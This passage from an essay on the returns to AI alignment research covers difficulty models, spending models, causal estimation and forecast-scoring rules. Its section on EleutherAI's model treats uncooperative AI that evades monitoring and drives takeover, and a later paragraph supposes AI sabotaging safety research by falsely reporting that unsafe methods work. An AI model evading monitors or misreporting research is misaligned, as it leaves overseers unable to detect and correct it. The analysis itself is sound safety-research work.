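He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. After z units of effort without success, one more unit has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, where a larger α means a thinner tail. In the log-uniform model, the chance is 1/(z ln(b/z)). In the example, the two agree at 10,000 researcher-years if α is about 0.22, and the next doubling of effort has a 14% chance of success under the Pareto distribution and 15% under the log-uniform model. By a million researcher-years, however, the Pareto distribution gives a 63% chance of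 success, while the log-uniform model gives certainty. People can therefore agree about the value of a few more researchers and still disagree about an enormous effort, such as the two million researcher-years in Bensinger's survey question.

### What one more researcher adds

Someone considering a career in alignment might take the field's chance of success and divide it by the amount of work that goes into it. In the example, judged at the start, 10,000 researcher-years give a 33% chance, so each would seem to be worth 0.0033 points. That is the average effect. The newcomer's contribution is the marginal effect, which is the slope of the curve:

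F′(R) = 1 / (R ln(b/a))

At 10,000 researcher-years this comes to about 0.0014 points, less than half the average. The average exceeds the marginal effect by a factor of ln(R/a), which is 2.3 here and 4.6 at 100,000 researcher-years, so the shortcut overstates a newcomer's effect more as the field does more work. Below about 2,700 researcher-years it understates the effect, because the first 1,000 achieve nothing in this model and lower the average.

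Real returns may not be this smooth. A large, well-run organisation might solve a problem that the same people couldn't solve separately, in which case the marginal effect would rise over some range. Researchers also differ greatly in how much they contribute. If a few do most of the useful work, a newcomer who doesn't know how good she will be should expect to contribute the mean amount, which is well above the median.

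The upper limit b, which is probably the hardest number to guess, matters surprisingly little to the value of the next researcher. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, writes the chance of success from an extra unit of resources as k/z, where z is the total so far and k measures how tractable the problem is:

k = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of success by the time people have spent y, and θ corrects for the chance that a solution is still far out of reach. The term 1/ln(y/z) is 0.22 if y is 100 times the effort so far, and 0.11 if y is 10,000 times that effort. Two people could therefore disagree about y by a factor of a hundred and about the value of an extra researcher by only a factor of two. But p can be almost zero, as it is for a perpetual-motion machine, and so can θ, as it is for sending people to other stars, which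 may be possible but not soon. People who disagree sharply about the value of more alignment research therefore probably disagree about p or θ.

### Deadlines, slow work and lopsided difficulty

In that follow-up, the benefit of extra money is that a solution arrives sooner. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt estimates a benefit of about $22 for every dollar spent, using rough numbers that he says need better research. Unlike a fusion reactor, which is useful whenever it arrives, an alignment method is probably useless if it arrives after a takeover. So for alignment, only the work that people complete before some deadline counts, and nobody knows when that deadline is.

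Suppose 2,000 researchers continue working after 10,000 researcher-years have failed to solve alignment, with difficulty as in the table. If the dangerous systems arrive in five years, the total reaches 20,000 researcher-years and the chance of success is 15%. If they arrive in twenty years, the total reaches 50,000 and the chance is 35%. An extra 1,000 researcher-years now would add 1.1 percentage points with the early deadline but only 0.4 with the late one, because it would be a smaller share of the total. Even someone who gives the early deadline only a 30% chance would expect about as much benefit from the early case (0.3 × 1.1) as from the late one (0.7 × 0.4).

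Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, makes this argument formally. He compares the value of a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with the value of work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

In this formula, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates, and received eight for the first ratio and five for each of the others. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which make work on the early case about three times as valuable as work on the later one. With the first ratio at its median, the lowest answers for the other two make early-case work 0.15 times as valuable, and the highest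 make it 20 times as valuable. He also tried a version in which work attracts further work, so that both fields keep growing exponentially. In that version, work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates are more than a decade old, but the argument for giving unlikely early deadlines extra weight doesn't depend on them.

In the model, a researcher-year also yields the same amount of progress whether two people work for five years or ten people work for one. But some research has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. If a solution needs eight such experiments and each takes a year, no number of researchers can meet a five-year deadline. A milder assumption is that a field's output rises with the square root of its headcount, so four times as many people get twice as much done.

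| From 10,000 failed researcher-years (invented figures) | Effective researcher-years added | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 researchers for 5 years | 10,000 | 15% |
| 4,000 researchers for 5 years, fully parallel work | 20,000 | 24% |
| 4,000 researchers for 5 years, square-root rule | 14,100 | 19% |
| 2,000 researchers for 10 years | 20,000 | 24% |

Under the square-root rule, doubling the staff adds only 4 points, but doubling the time still adds 9.

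A lopsided distribution of difficulty changes the answer even more. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance that alignment takes less than 10,000 researcher-years, gives a 45% chance that no feasible effort would be enough, and spreads the other 10% evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10,000 and a million. If 10,000 researcher-years have failed, the next doubling adds less than 3 points to the probability of success, and a hundredfold increase adds only 18. If nobody can tell whether they have failed, the next doubling adds 1.5 points. Optimists who think present methods are enough and pessimists who think nothing will work can therefore agree that more research would achieve little.

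In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt suggested handling problems that may be impossible by multiplying the chance of success by the probability that a solution exists, which falls as work fails. Someone who starts at 80% should be at about 73% after 10,000 failed researcher-years in the running example, and the next doubling would then add 11 percentage points instead of 15.

### Spending as a share of GDP

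Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks a different question: how much income should people give up to lower the risk? Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford. The event in his model is human extinction caused by AI, whether through misuse or through the AI itself, so its absence doesn't imply that alignment succeeded. He writes the risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

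where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people and x is what each of them spends. The parameter α sets how well the money works. Jones chooses it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if people spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. He calls this fraction ξ. If people spend a share s of GDP every year for T years, the formula becomes

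risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending 1% of GDP a year would remove about 7% of the removable risk and lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.97%. No amount of spending could bring it below 0.5%.

That is a small reduction, but Jones values a life at $10 million, in line with US government practice, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He then finds the level of spending at which the last dollar's reduction in risk is just worth the consumption that people give up. In the baseline, that level is 15.8% of GDP a year, without counting future generations.

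| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| ξ = 0.2 (money works less well) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 (money works better) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| φ = 0.2 (less of the risk is removable) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| φ = 0.8 (more of the risk is removable) | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| T = 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| T = 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

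The weakest input is ξ. Jones doesn't derive it from any record of what safety spending has achieved, which would be hard to do because nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on a research problem. The best budget is smaller than the baseline when spending is very effective, because less money is enough. But very ineffective spending isn't worthwhile, so the best budget drops from 7.2% of GDP at ξ = 0.2 to zero at ξ = 0.1.

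Jones ran ten million simulations in which ξ ranged from 0 to 0.99, δ₀ ranged from 0 to 2%, and several other inputs varied. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities that safety spending works. He told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

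Jones's curve and the log-uniform one both show diminishing returns, but they differ for small budgets. His formula is equivalent to a threshold model in which the problem has a probability φ of being solvable and, if it is, each extra dollar has the same chance of solving it as the one before. With the baseline values, a field that spends 0.001% of GDP a year removes about 0.007% of the removable risk over ten years, and doubling its spending raises that to 0.014%. In the log-uniform example, a doubling adds 10 to 15 percentage points however small the field is, as long as it has passed the minimum a. A funder who wants to double a small field therefore has to decide whether its present effort is already within the range where a solution is plausible, and she can't determine that from Jones's calculations.

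### Four probabilities without a budget

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the risk into four probabilities. In their model, p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within some period. If it arrives, p₂ is the probability that it takes over society's main decisions. They call this step a takeover even when it is voluntary and benign. The AI's goals are then misaligned with human flourishing with probability p₃. If they are aligned at first, p₄ is the probability that the AI cannot correct them when circumstances change or people learn something new. Both kinds of failure lead to doom, which means extinction or permanent disempowerment:

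p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of these four probabilities. They made up several sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known people's p(doom), and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. The table below lists three of the sets, with the last column calculated from the formula.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if p₃ fell to zero |
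|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 8% |

The first two sets give almost the same p(doom), but removing the risk of initial misalignment would cut p(doom) by a third in one and by less than a quarter in the other. In the last set, it would cut p(doom) by nearly half, although initial misalignment is much less likely there. Research that made an AI's goals easier to correct later would lower p₄ instead, and would help most in the sets where p₄ is large.

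The formula doesn't include a budget. Growiec and Prettner say that the chance of alignment will depend greatly on investment in safety research, but they don't specify how much a given investment would lower p₃. Instead they ask what a benevolent planner would pay to reduce p(doom) to zero, and conclude that even a low probability of doom justifies substantial investment. The planner's willingness to pay measures what a solution would be worth, but doesn't show whether money can buy one, which Jones tries to capture with ξ.

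### A race between monitoring and evasion

Neither economic model describes what the effort consists of. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, published in 2026 by a non-profit research group, looks at the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is cooperative, and some is uncooperative, meaning that it makes later systems harder to oversee and passes this tendency on to them. The model follows the uncooperative share, q_u, as AI labour grows. Its clock counts growth in AI labour instead of months, and a prime (′) marks a rate of change on that clock:

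q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

F_u = (1 − O_fix)(k_cu q_c + k_hu q_h + k_uu q_u)

F_u is the production of new uncooperative labour and F is all new production, after subtracting work that safety filters destroy. The share q_u moves towards F_u/F at a speed set by γ, the rate at which new systems replace old ones. Uncooperative labour has three sources. Cooperative AI (q_c) and humans (q_h) produce some by accident, at the "leakage" rates k_cu and k_hu, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself at the rate k_uu. Developers stop a fraction of all this, O_fix, which depends on three stocks:

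O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

b′ = F_m/F − ρb − b,  s′ = ρb − s,  e′ = F_e/F − e

F_m = c_m(q_c + q_h/a_AI/H),  F_e = c₀F + a_E/M c_m q_u

Here b stands for problems developers have found but not fixed, s for problems they have fixed, and e for everything that hides misbehaviour. Humans and cooperative AI find problems (F_m), and developers fix them at rate ρ. Evasion (F_e) grows partly because larger systems are harder to observe and partly because uncooperative AI works on it. The ratio a_AI/H compares AI with humans at monitoring, and a_E/M compares evasion with monitoring. All three stocks shrink relative to AI labour as that labour grows, so developers have to keep finding and fixing problems to maintain their progress.

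| Input | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that monitoring covers today | 50% | Tests of monitors with catch rates of about 30% to 90%, and cybersecurity data |
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | An observed rate of about 2.5%, divided by the 50% |
| Leakage, k_cu and k_hu | 0.062 | The value that would keep today's share in balance; EleutherAI assumes it is equal for humans and AI |
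| Self-reproduction, k_uu | 1 | A starting point without strong evidence |
| Evasion against monitoring, a_E/M | 2 | A guess; EleutherAI has no strong reason to rule out 10 |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halves about every four months in tests that Anthropic published |

With these values, the uncooperative share levels off at about 25%. At that point monitoring covers about 34% of misbehaviour, and developers have fixed about 19%. New uncooperative labour is 0.062 × 0.75 from leakage plus 0.25 from self-reproduction, or about 0.30. Developers stop 19% of it, which leaves 0.24 out of a total production of 0.96, so the share stays at 25%. Coverage is lower than today's 50% because less cooperative labour is looking for problems and more uncooperative labour is hiding them.

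The 25% is a share of labour, not a probability of failure. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The closest thing to a probability of success is that about 35% of simulations ended well when the uncertain inputs were drawn at random. That figure depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, which included some very high leakage rates. It also assumes that safety policy stays the same throughout.

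The outcome depends heavily on the guesses. Either halving the leakage rate between AI systems or lowering k_uu from 1 to under 0.7 brings the long-run share below 10%. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post, reports that raising k_uu by only 3–4% leads to a full takeover in the model. Most misbehaviour today doesn't spread to later systems, but EleutherAI assumes that all of it does because it expects such spread to become more common. If only a tenth of it did, the long-run share would be around 1.5%.

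In the model, roughly tripling the work on monitoring, relative to total investment in AI, keeps the uncooperative share below 10%. Speeding up fixes about sixfold has the same effect, but even an extremely high fix rate leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can only fix the problems they have found. These multiples depend on the central values of the other inputs being right and on monitoring growing in proportion to investment. Under the square-root rule from the earlier example, tripling monitoring would take nine times the investment.

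### AI labour and time

AI systems could eventually do far more safety research than people can, which would help a great deal under the threshold model. In the earlier example, 2,000 researchers working for five years bring the total to 20,000 researcher-years and the chance of success to 15%. If AI systems contribute the equivalent of another 90,000 researcher-years, the chance rises to 52%. If a quarter of that AI labour is uncooperative and achieves nothing, the chance is still about 47%, because it grows with the logarithm of total research.

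Sabotage by an AI system would be worse than wasted effort, because the system could report that an unsafe method works, and people who believed it might stop looking for a better one. Adding up researcher-years can't represent this, because the effort would look large and the problem would look solved. EleutherAI's model comes closer, because developers in it can see less as the uncooperative share of AI grows. The model assumes that AI is as good at monitoring as it is at building AI, although the result isn't very sensitive to this. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explainer from EleutherAI, says the most important unknown is instead how leakage and self-reproduction change once misbehaving systems no longer need human help to persist.

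The models also differ on how much extra time helps. In Jones's model, extra time before the danger arrives only adds years of spending, and each year is equally useful whether it comes early or late. When the period lengthens from five years to twenty, the best annual budget falls from 16.9% of GDP to 10.2%, and the remaining risk falls as well.

In the threshold model, the value of an extra year depends on how much work gets done in it. An extra year for the 2,000 researchers adds about 2 percentage points to their chance of success. If it comes when AI systems can do the equivalent of another 18,000 researcher-years of work, it adds 15 points. This favours delaying close to the deadline, when more labour is available, provided that the AI systems are trustworthy and the year really goes to safety work. Planning for such a delay would be risky, though, because nobody knows when the deadline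 is.

In EleutherAI's model, slower AI progress helps only if safety work doesn't slow down with it. The fix rate ρ is the doubling time of AI labour, about five months, divided by the halving time of known misbehaviour, about four months. If AI labour took ten months to double and fixes kept their pace, ρ would double. If AI systems make most of the fixes, AI labour growth and fixes could slow down together, leaving ρ unchanged. The world would then follow the same path over more months. That might still help if governments used the time to respond, but the model leaves out changes in policy.

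EleutherAI tried to quantify the effect of time by modelling the ending of *AI 2027* in which people regain control. There, the developers return to a design they can monitor better, slow down AI progress and move most of their computing power to safety. EleutherAI set leakage at 0.9, far above its central value, and found that both monitoring and fixing would have to become about 30 times more productive to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. It estimated that, in the story, AI progress slows tenfold and safety investment increases tenfold. With the square-root rule, these multiply to 10 × √10, or about 32, close to the 30 required.

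In this calculation, slowing down contributes a factor of 10 and the extra investment only about 3. Getting the full factor of 30 from investment alone would take about 900 times the original amount. But EleutherAI took the inputs from a work of fiction, and warns that the result would be very different if leakage were 0.8 or 0.99. The tenfold slowdown also contributes its full factor of 10 only because the calculation assumes that safety work continues at its old pace while everything else slows down.

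## Why conditioning on a strategy is difficult

Drawing a response curve requires assuming that people can set effort at will, but effort depends on circumstances, some of which also affect whether alignment succeeds. If a funder asks an expert for the chance of success with twice the spending, the expert can picture a future in which spending happens to double, or the present world with a doubling imposed on it. The two estimates can differ a great deal, and the funder needs the one for the imposed doubling.

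### Observing high effort and imposing it

The conditional estimate, written P(S | R), is the probability of success S after learning that people chose the allocation R. The interventional estimate, written P(S | do(R)), is the probability of success if someone imposed R without changing anything that came before it. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

In the invented example below, success means that no AI takeover happens, and people tend to try harder when the problem is hard.

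| Invented figures | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that people choose high effort | 80% | 20% |
| Success with low effort | 20% | 80% |
| Success with high effort | 50% | 95% |

High effort helps in both columns, by 30 points if alignment is hard and by 15 if it is easy. But anyone who learns that people chose high effort should also conclude that alignment is probably hard. The probability of "hard" rises from 50% to 80%, and after low effort it falls to 20%. The conditional estimates are therefore:

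P(S | high) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%

P(S | low) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%

Imposing an effort reveals nothing about difficulty, so the two columns keep their equal weights:

P(S | do(high)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%

P(S | do(low)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

Imposing high effort raises the chance of success by 22.5 points, but a funder who compared the conditional estimates would think it lowers the chance by 9. This is because the worlds that get high effort are mostly the hard ones. With low effort, they would have had a 32% chance of success, 36 points lower than the worlds where people chose low effort. High effort adds 27 points in them, which still leaves them 9 points lower.

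Both calculations use the same success rates and differ only in how they weight the difficulty D:

P(S | R) = Σ P(D | R) × P(S | R, D)

P(S | do(R)) = Σ P(D) × P(S | R, D)

D is a confounder, meaning it affects both the effort and the outcome. The second formula is correct only if D covers all the confounders, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all.

Conditional estimates are still useful for calculating the overall chance of success. Because high and low effort are equally likely, that chance is the average of the two conditional estimates, 59% and 68%, which is 63.5%. Averaging the interventional estimates would incorrectly give 61.25%. Similarly, calculating the overall risk of takeover from Greenblatt's plans requires conditional estimates, while calculating the benefit of a campaign that moves the world from Plan D to Plan C requires interventional ones. The same figures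 can serve both purposes only if the worlds that follow different plans are otherwise alike.

Other confounders make effort look better than it is. A society competent enough to fund alignment well is probably also competent at inspecting AI companies and negotiating with rivals. Suppose a society is equally likely to be competent or not, and that a competent one chooses high effort 80% of the time and an incompetent one 20%. High effort raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% in a competent society and from 30% to 40% in an incompetent one. Success then follows high effort 64% of the time and low effort 36% of the time, a gap of 28 percentage points, although high effort raises the chance of success by only 10 points in either society.

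Lead time also tends to make safety effort and success go together, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can do more safety work and is under less pressure to release a system early. Rapid progress in AI probably has the opposite effect, since it attracts money to safety research but leaves less time to use it. Two experts who agree on what effort achieves could still disagree about whether conditioning on more effort should raise or lower the estimated chance of success, because one sees effort mainly as a response to danger and the other as a sign of good government.

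### Gaps in the hypothetical

Even when a question is clearly about an intervention, it can leave out most of what the answer depends on. For example, "Governments spend ten times as much on alignment research" doesn't specify who would run the programme, when it would start or what rival developers would do in the meantime. The money might go to a new ministry that has no researchers yet, or to groups that already have more good applicants than positions.

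When the description of a strategy leaves gaps, respondents fill them in themselves, and some imagine the best version of the strategy while others imagine the worst. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of success would be 65% under a good version, 50% under an average one and 45% under a bad one, and that the three are equally likely. Both should answer about 53%. If one pictures the good version and the other the bad one, they will answer 65% and 45% and seem to disagree about alignment. Something like this happened in Bensinger's survey, where not everyone pictured the ideal effort he had described.

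People also react to a programme. If governments add $1 billion a year and private donors respond by moving $400 million to other causes, the field gains only $600 million. An AI company might release a system sooner because the new research makes it look safe. An interventional estimate should include these reactions, because it holds fixed only what came before the intervention. An expert who assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same is estimating something else, and will often be too optimistic.

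Very unlikely hypotheticals are the hardest, because the world would have to differ in other ways for them to come true. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a public AI disaster, and governments would have a 50% chance of raising alignment spending a hundredfold after a disaster and a 0.5% chance otherwise. Then about half of the futures with a hundredfold increase contain a disaster. Experts answering an interventional question are supposed to ignore this correlation, but it is difficult to imagine such an increase without supplying a reason for it, as some of Bensinger's respondents found.

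A question can close each of these gaps by stating a little more.

| Fault | What the question should state |
|---|---|
| Effort is evidence of something else | A cause unrelated to how hard alignment is or how competent society is, such as a coin toss |
| The strategy is vague | The amount, the recipients, who runs the programme, when it starts and ends, and what happens without it |
| The respondent imagines the best or worst version | An ordinary standard of management, or separate estimates for good and bad versions with a probability for each |
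| Other people adapt | Who learns of the programme, and that rivals, funders and governments react as the respondent expects |
| The hypothetical is far-fetched | The smallest change to the expected course of events that would bring it about |
| "Success" is ambiguous | The exact event and a date |

Take the vague question "How much would ten times more funding improve our chances of solving alignment?" With the template, it might become:

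> On 1 January 2028, a foundation that has never worked on AI tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the foundation gives $500 million a year for five years to alignment researchers outside AI companies. The organisations that already make such grants choose the recipients and manage the money about as well as they manage their current funds. If it lands tails, the foundation spends the money on malaria prevention. Nothing before the toss differs between the two cases. Everyone learns the result at once, and other funders, AI companies and governments react as you expect them to. For each case, what is the probability that, before 1 January 2045, no AI system gains lasting control against the wishes of the people who built or govern it?

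Because a coin flip decides the spending, respondents have no reason to infer that alignment is harder after heads than after tails. The new question is also narrower, since it replaces a tenfold increase from an unspecified source with a sum that one rich donor could give. A tenfold increase by governments would need a separate question that specifies what caused it. Respondents will still disagree about how AI companies would react, but not because they read the question differently.

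### Conditional markets

A conditional prediction market replaces the questionnaire with bets. One contract might pay $1 if governments choose high effort and alignment succeeds. If they choose low effort, the organiser cancels every trade and refunds the traders. A second market works the same way for low effort.

Because trades are refunded if governments don't choose the specified level of effort, a contract's price reflects the conditional estimate. In the worked example, alignment succeeds in 59% of the cases where the high-effort trades stand, so the high-effort contract is worth 59 cents. A trader who paid 72.5 cents, the interventional value, would lose an average of 13.5 cents when governments chose high effort. The low-effort contract would cost 68 cents, so a government that took the prices as advice would wrongly choose low effort.

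The blogger Dynomight made this criticism in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), which compares conditional markets to observational studies. A market that year put the chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The difference doesn't show that a no-fly zone would be dangerous, because declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to escalate in other ways. Causation can also run backwards. A climate treaty that does nothing could be associated with rising emissions because rising emissions frighten voters into demanding it.

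These examples don't show whether the problem remains when the market itself makes the decision, as it would under futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for government by decision markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later post by Dynomight, argues that it does, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that this is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay $1 if it lands heads, and cancel trades on the other coin.

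Coin B can be a better bet than coin A even though A is the better choice. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and anyone holding B gets a refund. If B always lands heads, its holders collect $1. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, turned this into a real market. The organisers were to reveal whether B always lands heads or always lands tails a day before the close, and until then traders bid B far above A.

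Those prices were right again by the close, because everyone knew by then which kind of coin B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a version with an unpredictable end, in which each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal which kind of coin B is. In 100 runs, about 50 would close before the reveal. If B has the higher price, the organisers flip it in all 50 of those runs, and it lands heads in an average of 29.5. In the other 50, B is the heads coin in an average of 29.5 runs, and the contract pays. It is the tails coin in the remaining 20.5, and traders get their money back. Trades in B stand in 79.5 runs and pay in 59, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents (59/79.5). The organisers would therefore flip B, the worse coin, whenever the market closed early. By the same arithmetic, B would cost more than A even if its chance of being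 the heads coin were only 43%.

The bias is weaker for a trader whose purchase might decide which coin the organisers flip. She can't assume that somebody else has checked coin B if the price is high only because she bought.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone makes the decision. If the information arrives before traders set prices, or never arrives, the bias goes away. For the market with an unpredictable end, he suggests holding a new market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" as a third option.

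His post *Decision Selection Bias* adds that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices lack. Organisers should therefore let the market decide, or let the decision-makers trade on what they know, and should announce when the decision will be made shortly beforehand. Letting the market decide would work in the worked example. If governments bound themselves to follow the prices and traders knew nothing about difficulty beyond the 50:50 odds, effort would no longer depend on difficulty. The high-effort contract would then be worth 72.5 cents and the low-effort contract 50 cents, so the prices would favour high effort.

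Hanson's conditions seem realistic for a company deciding on a fixed date whether to dismiss its chief executive, but less so for alignment. Many governments and companies decide over years, with no fixed date, how much effort to put into alignment, while evidence about the difficulty of the problem keeps arriving. Much of that evidence is inside AI companies, whose employees probably couldn't trade on it freely.

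Hanson and Dynomight agree that another solution is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss makes the decision. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses, using the prices as a guide. Because bets count only when the choice is random, the prices reflect causal effects. Hanson considers it less wasteful to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise have adopted. A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would then have to be conditional on the *random* rejections. They probably would, at least for proposals whose acceptance is uncertain. If a proposal has an even chance of acceptance, only about one rejection in 21 would be random, and the others could still reflect information that traders lacked.

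### Paying for honest forecasts

If a decision-maker asks experts directly and pays them for accuracy, she can't score their forecasts about the options she doesn't choose, because she never sees those outcomes. This gives experts a reason to mislead her even if they care only about their score. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trades on an option nobody chooses have no financial consequences, so manipulating its price can be free.

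*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company that will invest in whichever of solar or wind energy looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company uses a version of the Brier score to pay her according to how much she improves the forecast for the option it chooses.

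If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she gives her true estimate for solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9 of a point. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of 40%, and nobody finds out that she lied about wind, because the company never tries it.

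Othman and Sandholm first identified this problem in 2010, for a single expert and a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues later proved a more general result. They call a combination of a decision rule and a payment rule strictly proper if an expert maximises her expected payment only by reporting her true beliefs, whatever the final decision probabilities are. They showed that this is possible only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an option that is certain to be rejected would expect the same payment from any given report, so the same report would be best for both, even though their honest reports differ.

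The decision-maker can restore the incentive by choosing at random and dividing the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. Suppose a government will pick high effort with 99% probability and low effort with 1%, and fines an expert $10,000 times the squared error of her forecast. A forecast of 50% for low effort has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so the basic fine is $2,500. If the government picks low effort, it divides this by 1% and fines her $250,000. She has a 1% chance of paying that, so her expected fine for the forecast is $2,500, the same as if the government always tested it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones are worth more.

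The decision-maker can make the probabilities of the bad options as small as she likes, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that tiny probabilities make the payments extremely variable and expose her to large losses. She must also carry out an option she believes is worse if the draw selects it.

A decision-maker who refuses to choose at random can still learn something from an expert. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers a decision-maker who always follows the expert's recommendation and pays the expert according to the forecast and the outcome. Paying for accuracy fails here because it rewards the expert for recommending whatever is easiest to predict. An expert paid by the Brier score would rather recommend an alignment strategy that is certain to fail (expected squared error 0) than one with a 60% chance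 of success (expected squared error 0.24).

Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second costs 2 cents, and so on. An expert who thinks the recommended strategy has a 60% chance of success buys 60 shares for $18.30 and expects them to pay $36, a profit of $17.70. With a strategy that has a 50% chance, she would buy 50 shares and expect a profit of $12.25. She therefore recommends the better strategy, and the number of shares she buys shows how likely she thinks it is to succeed.

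Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, without random choice, a decision-maker can pay an expert to be honest about which option is best and how much she can expect from it, but not about the rest of the distribution of outcomes or the options she rejects. If there are several experts, none can be allowed to profit from failure, so none can bet against the project. This is a serious limitation for a funder, because she wants to know how much more likely success is with her money than without it, and shares reveal only the chance of success under the option she takes.

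Some methods do better under stronger assumptions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score. If one of them is badly wrong about an option that nobody plans to choose, another can gain by making a forecast that gets it chosen. With a suitable decision rule, forecasters do best by being honest about every option, even though the choice isn't random. But the rival has to recognise the error, which is hard to count on when experts disagree so widely about alignment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) also lists proxy outcomes, which stand in for the result the decision would affect, as a known workaround.

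### What could be left to chance

A whole civilisation could hardly choose its strategy at random. No single body sets the world's alignment effort, so nobody could bind every government and company to the result of a draw. Even one government would struggle to convince experts that it would follow the draw. If they expected it to ignore a draw that selected low effort, they would again have no reason to be careful about the low-effort forecast. In the worked example, a real 1% chance of low effort would lower the chance of success by 0.225 percentage points, which is a one in 444 chance of causing a takeover that high effort would have prevented. Even with a draw, there would be only one outcome to score the forecasts against.

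Smaller decisions are easier to randomise. A funder with 100 proposals might be sure she wants to fund 20 and reject 60, but find it hard to rank the other 20. She could choose ten of those by lot and lose little, because she thinks they are about equally good. Before the draw, forecasters could estimate each team's chance of producing a result that another group can reproduce within two years, both with and without the grant. Every proposal in the draw has a 50% chance of a grant, so scores need only be doubled rather than multiplied by 100. The same method would work for computing time, places on training programmes or early access to a new model.

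She might not need a lottery if a panel of experts submits its forecasts simultaneously and in secret. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain technical conditions, experts who don't know each other's reports can't tell what the decision will be. Each expert then sees every option as having some chance of being chosen, even if the rule for choosing involves no randomness. This gives experts a reason to be honest, but it doesn't make funded and unfunded proposals comparable, as a lottery does.

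One round would be too small to measure the grants' effect. If six of the ten funded teams and three of the ten unfunded teams produced a reproducible result, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 21. After ten such rounds, the standard error would be about 7 points, and a 30-point difference would be hard to explain by chance. The funder would then know roughly how a grant near her funding line affects research output. She would still have to judge how far that output lowers the risk of a takeover.

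## Breaking the question into steps

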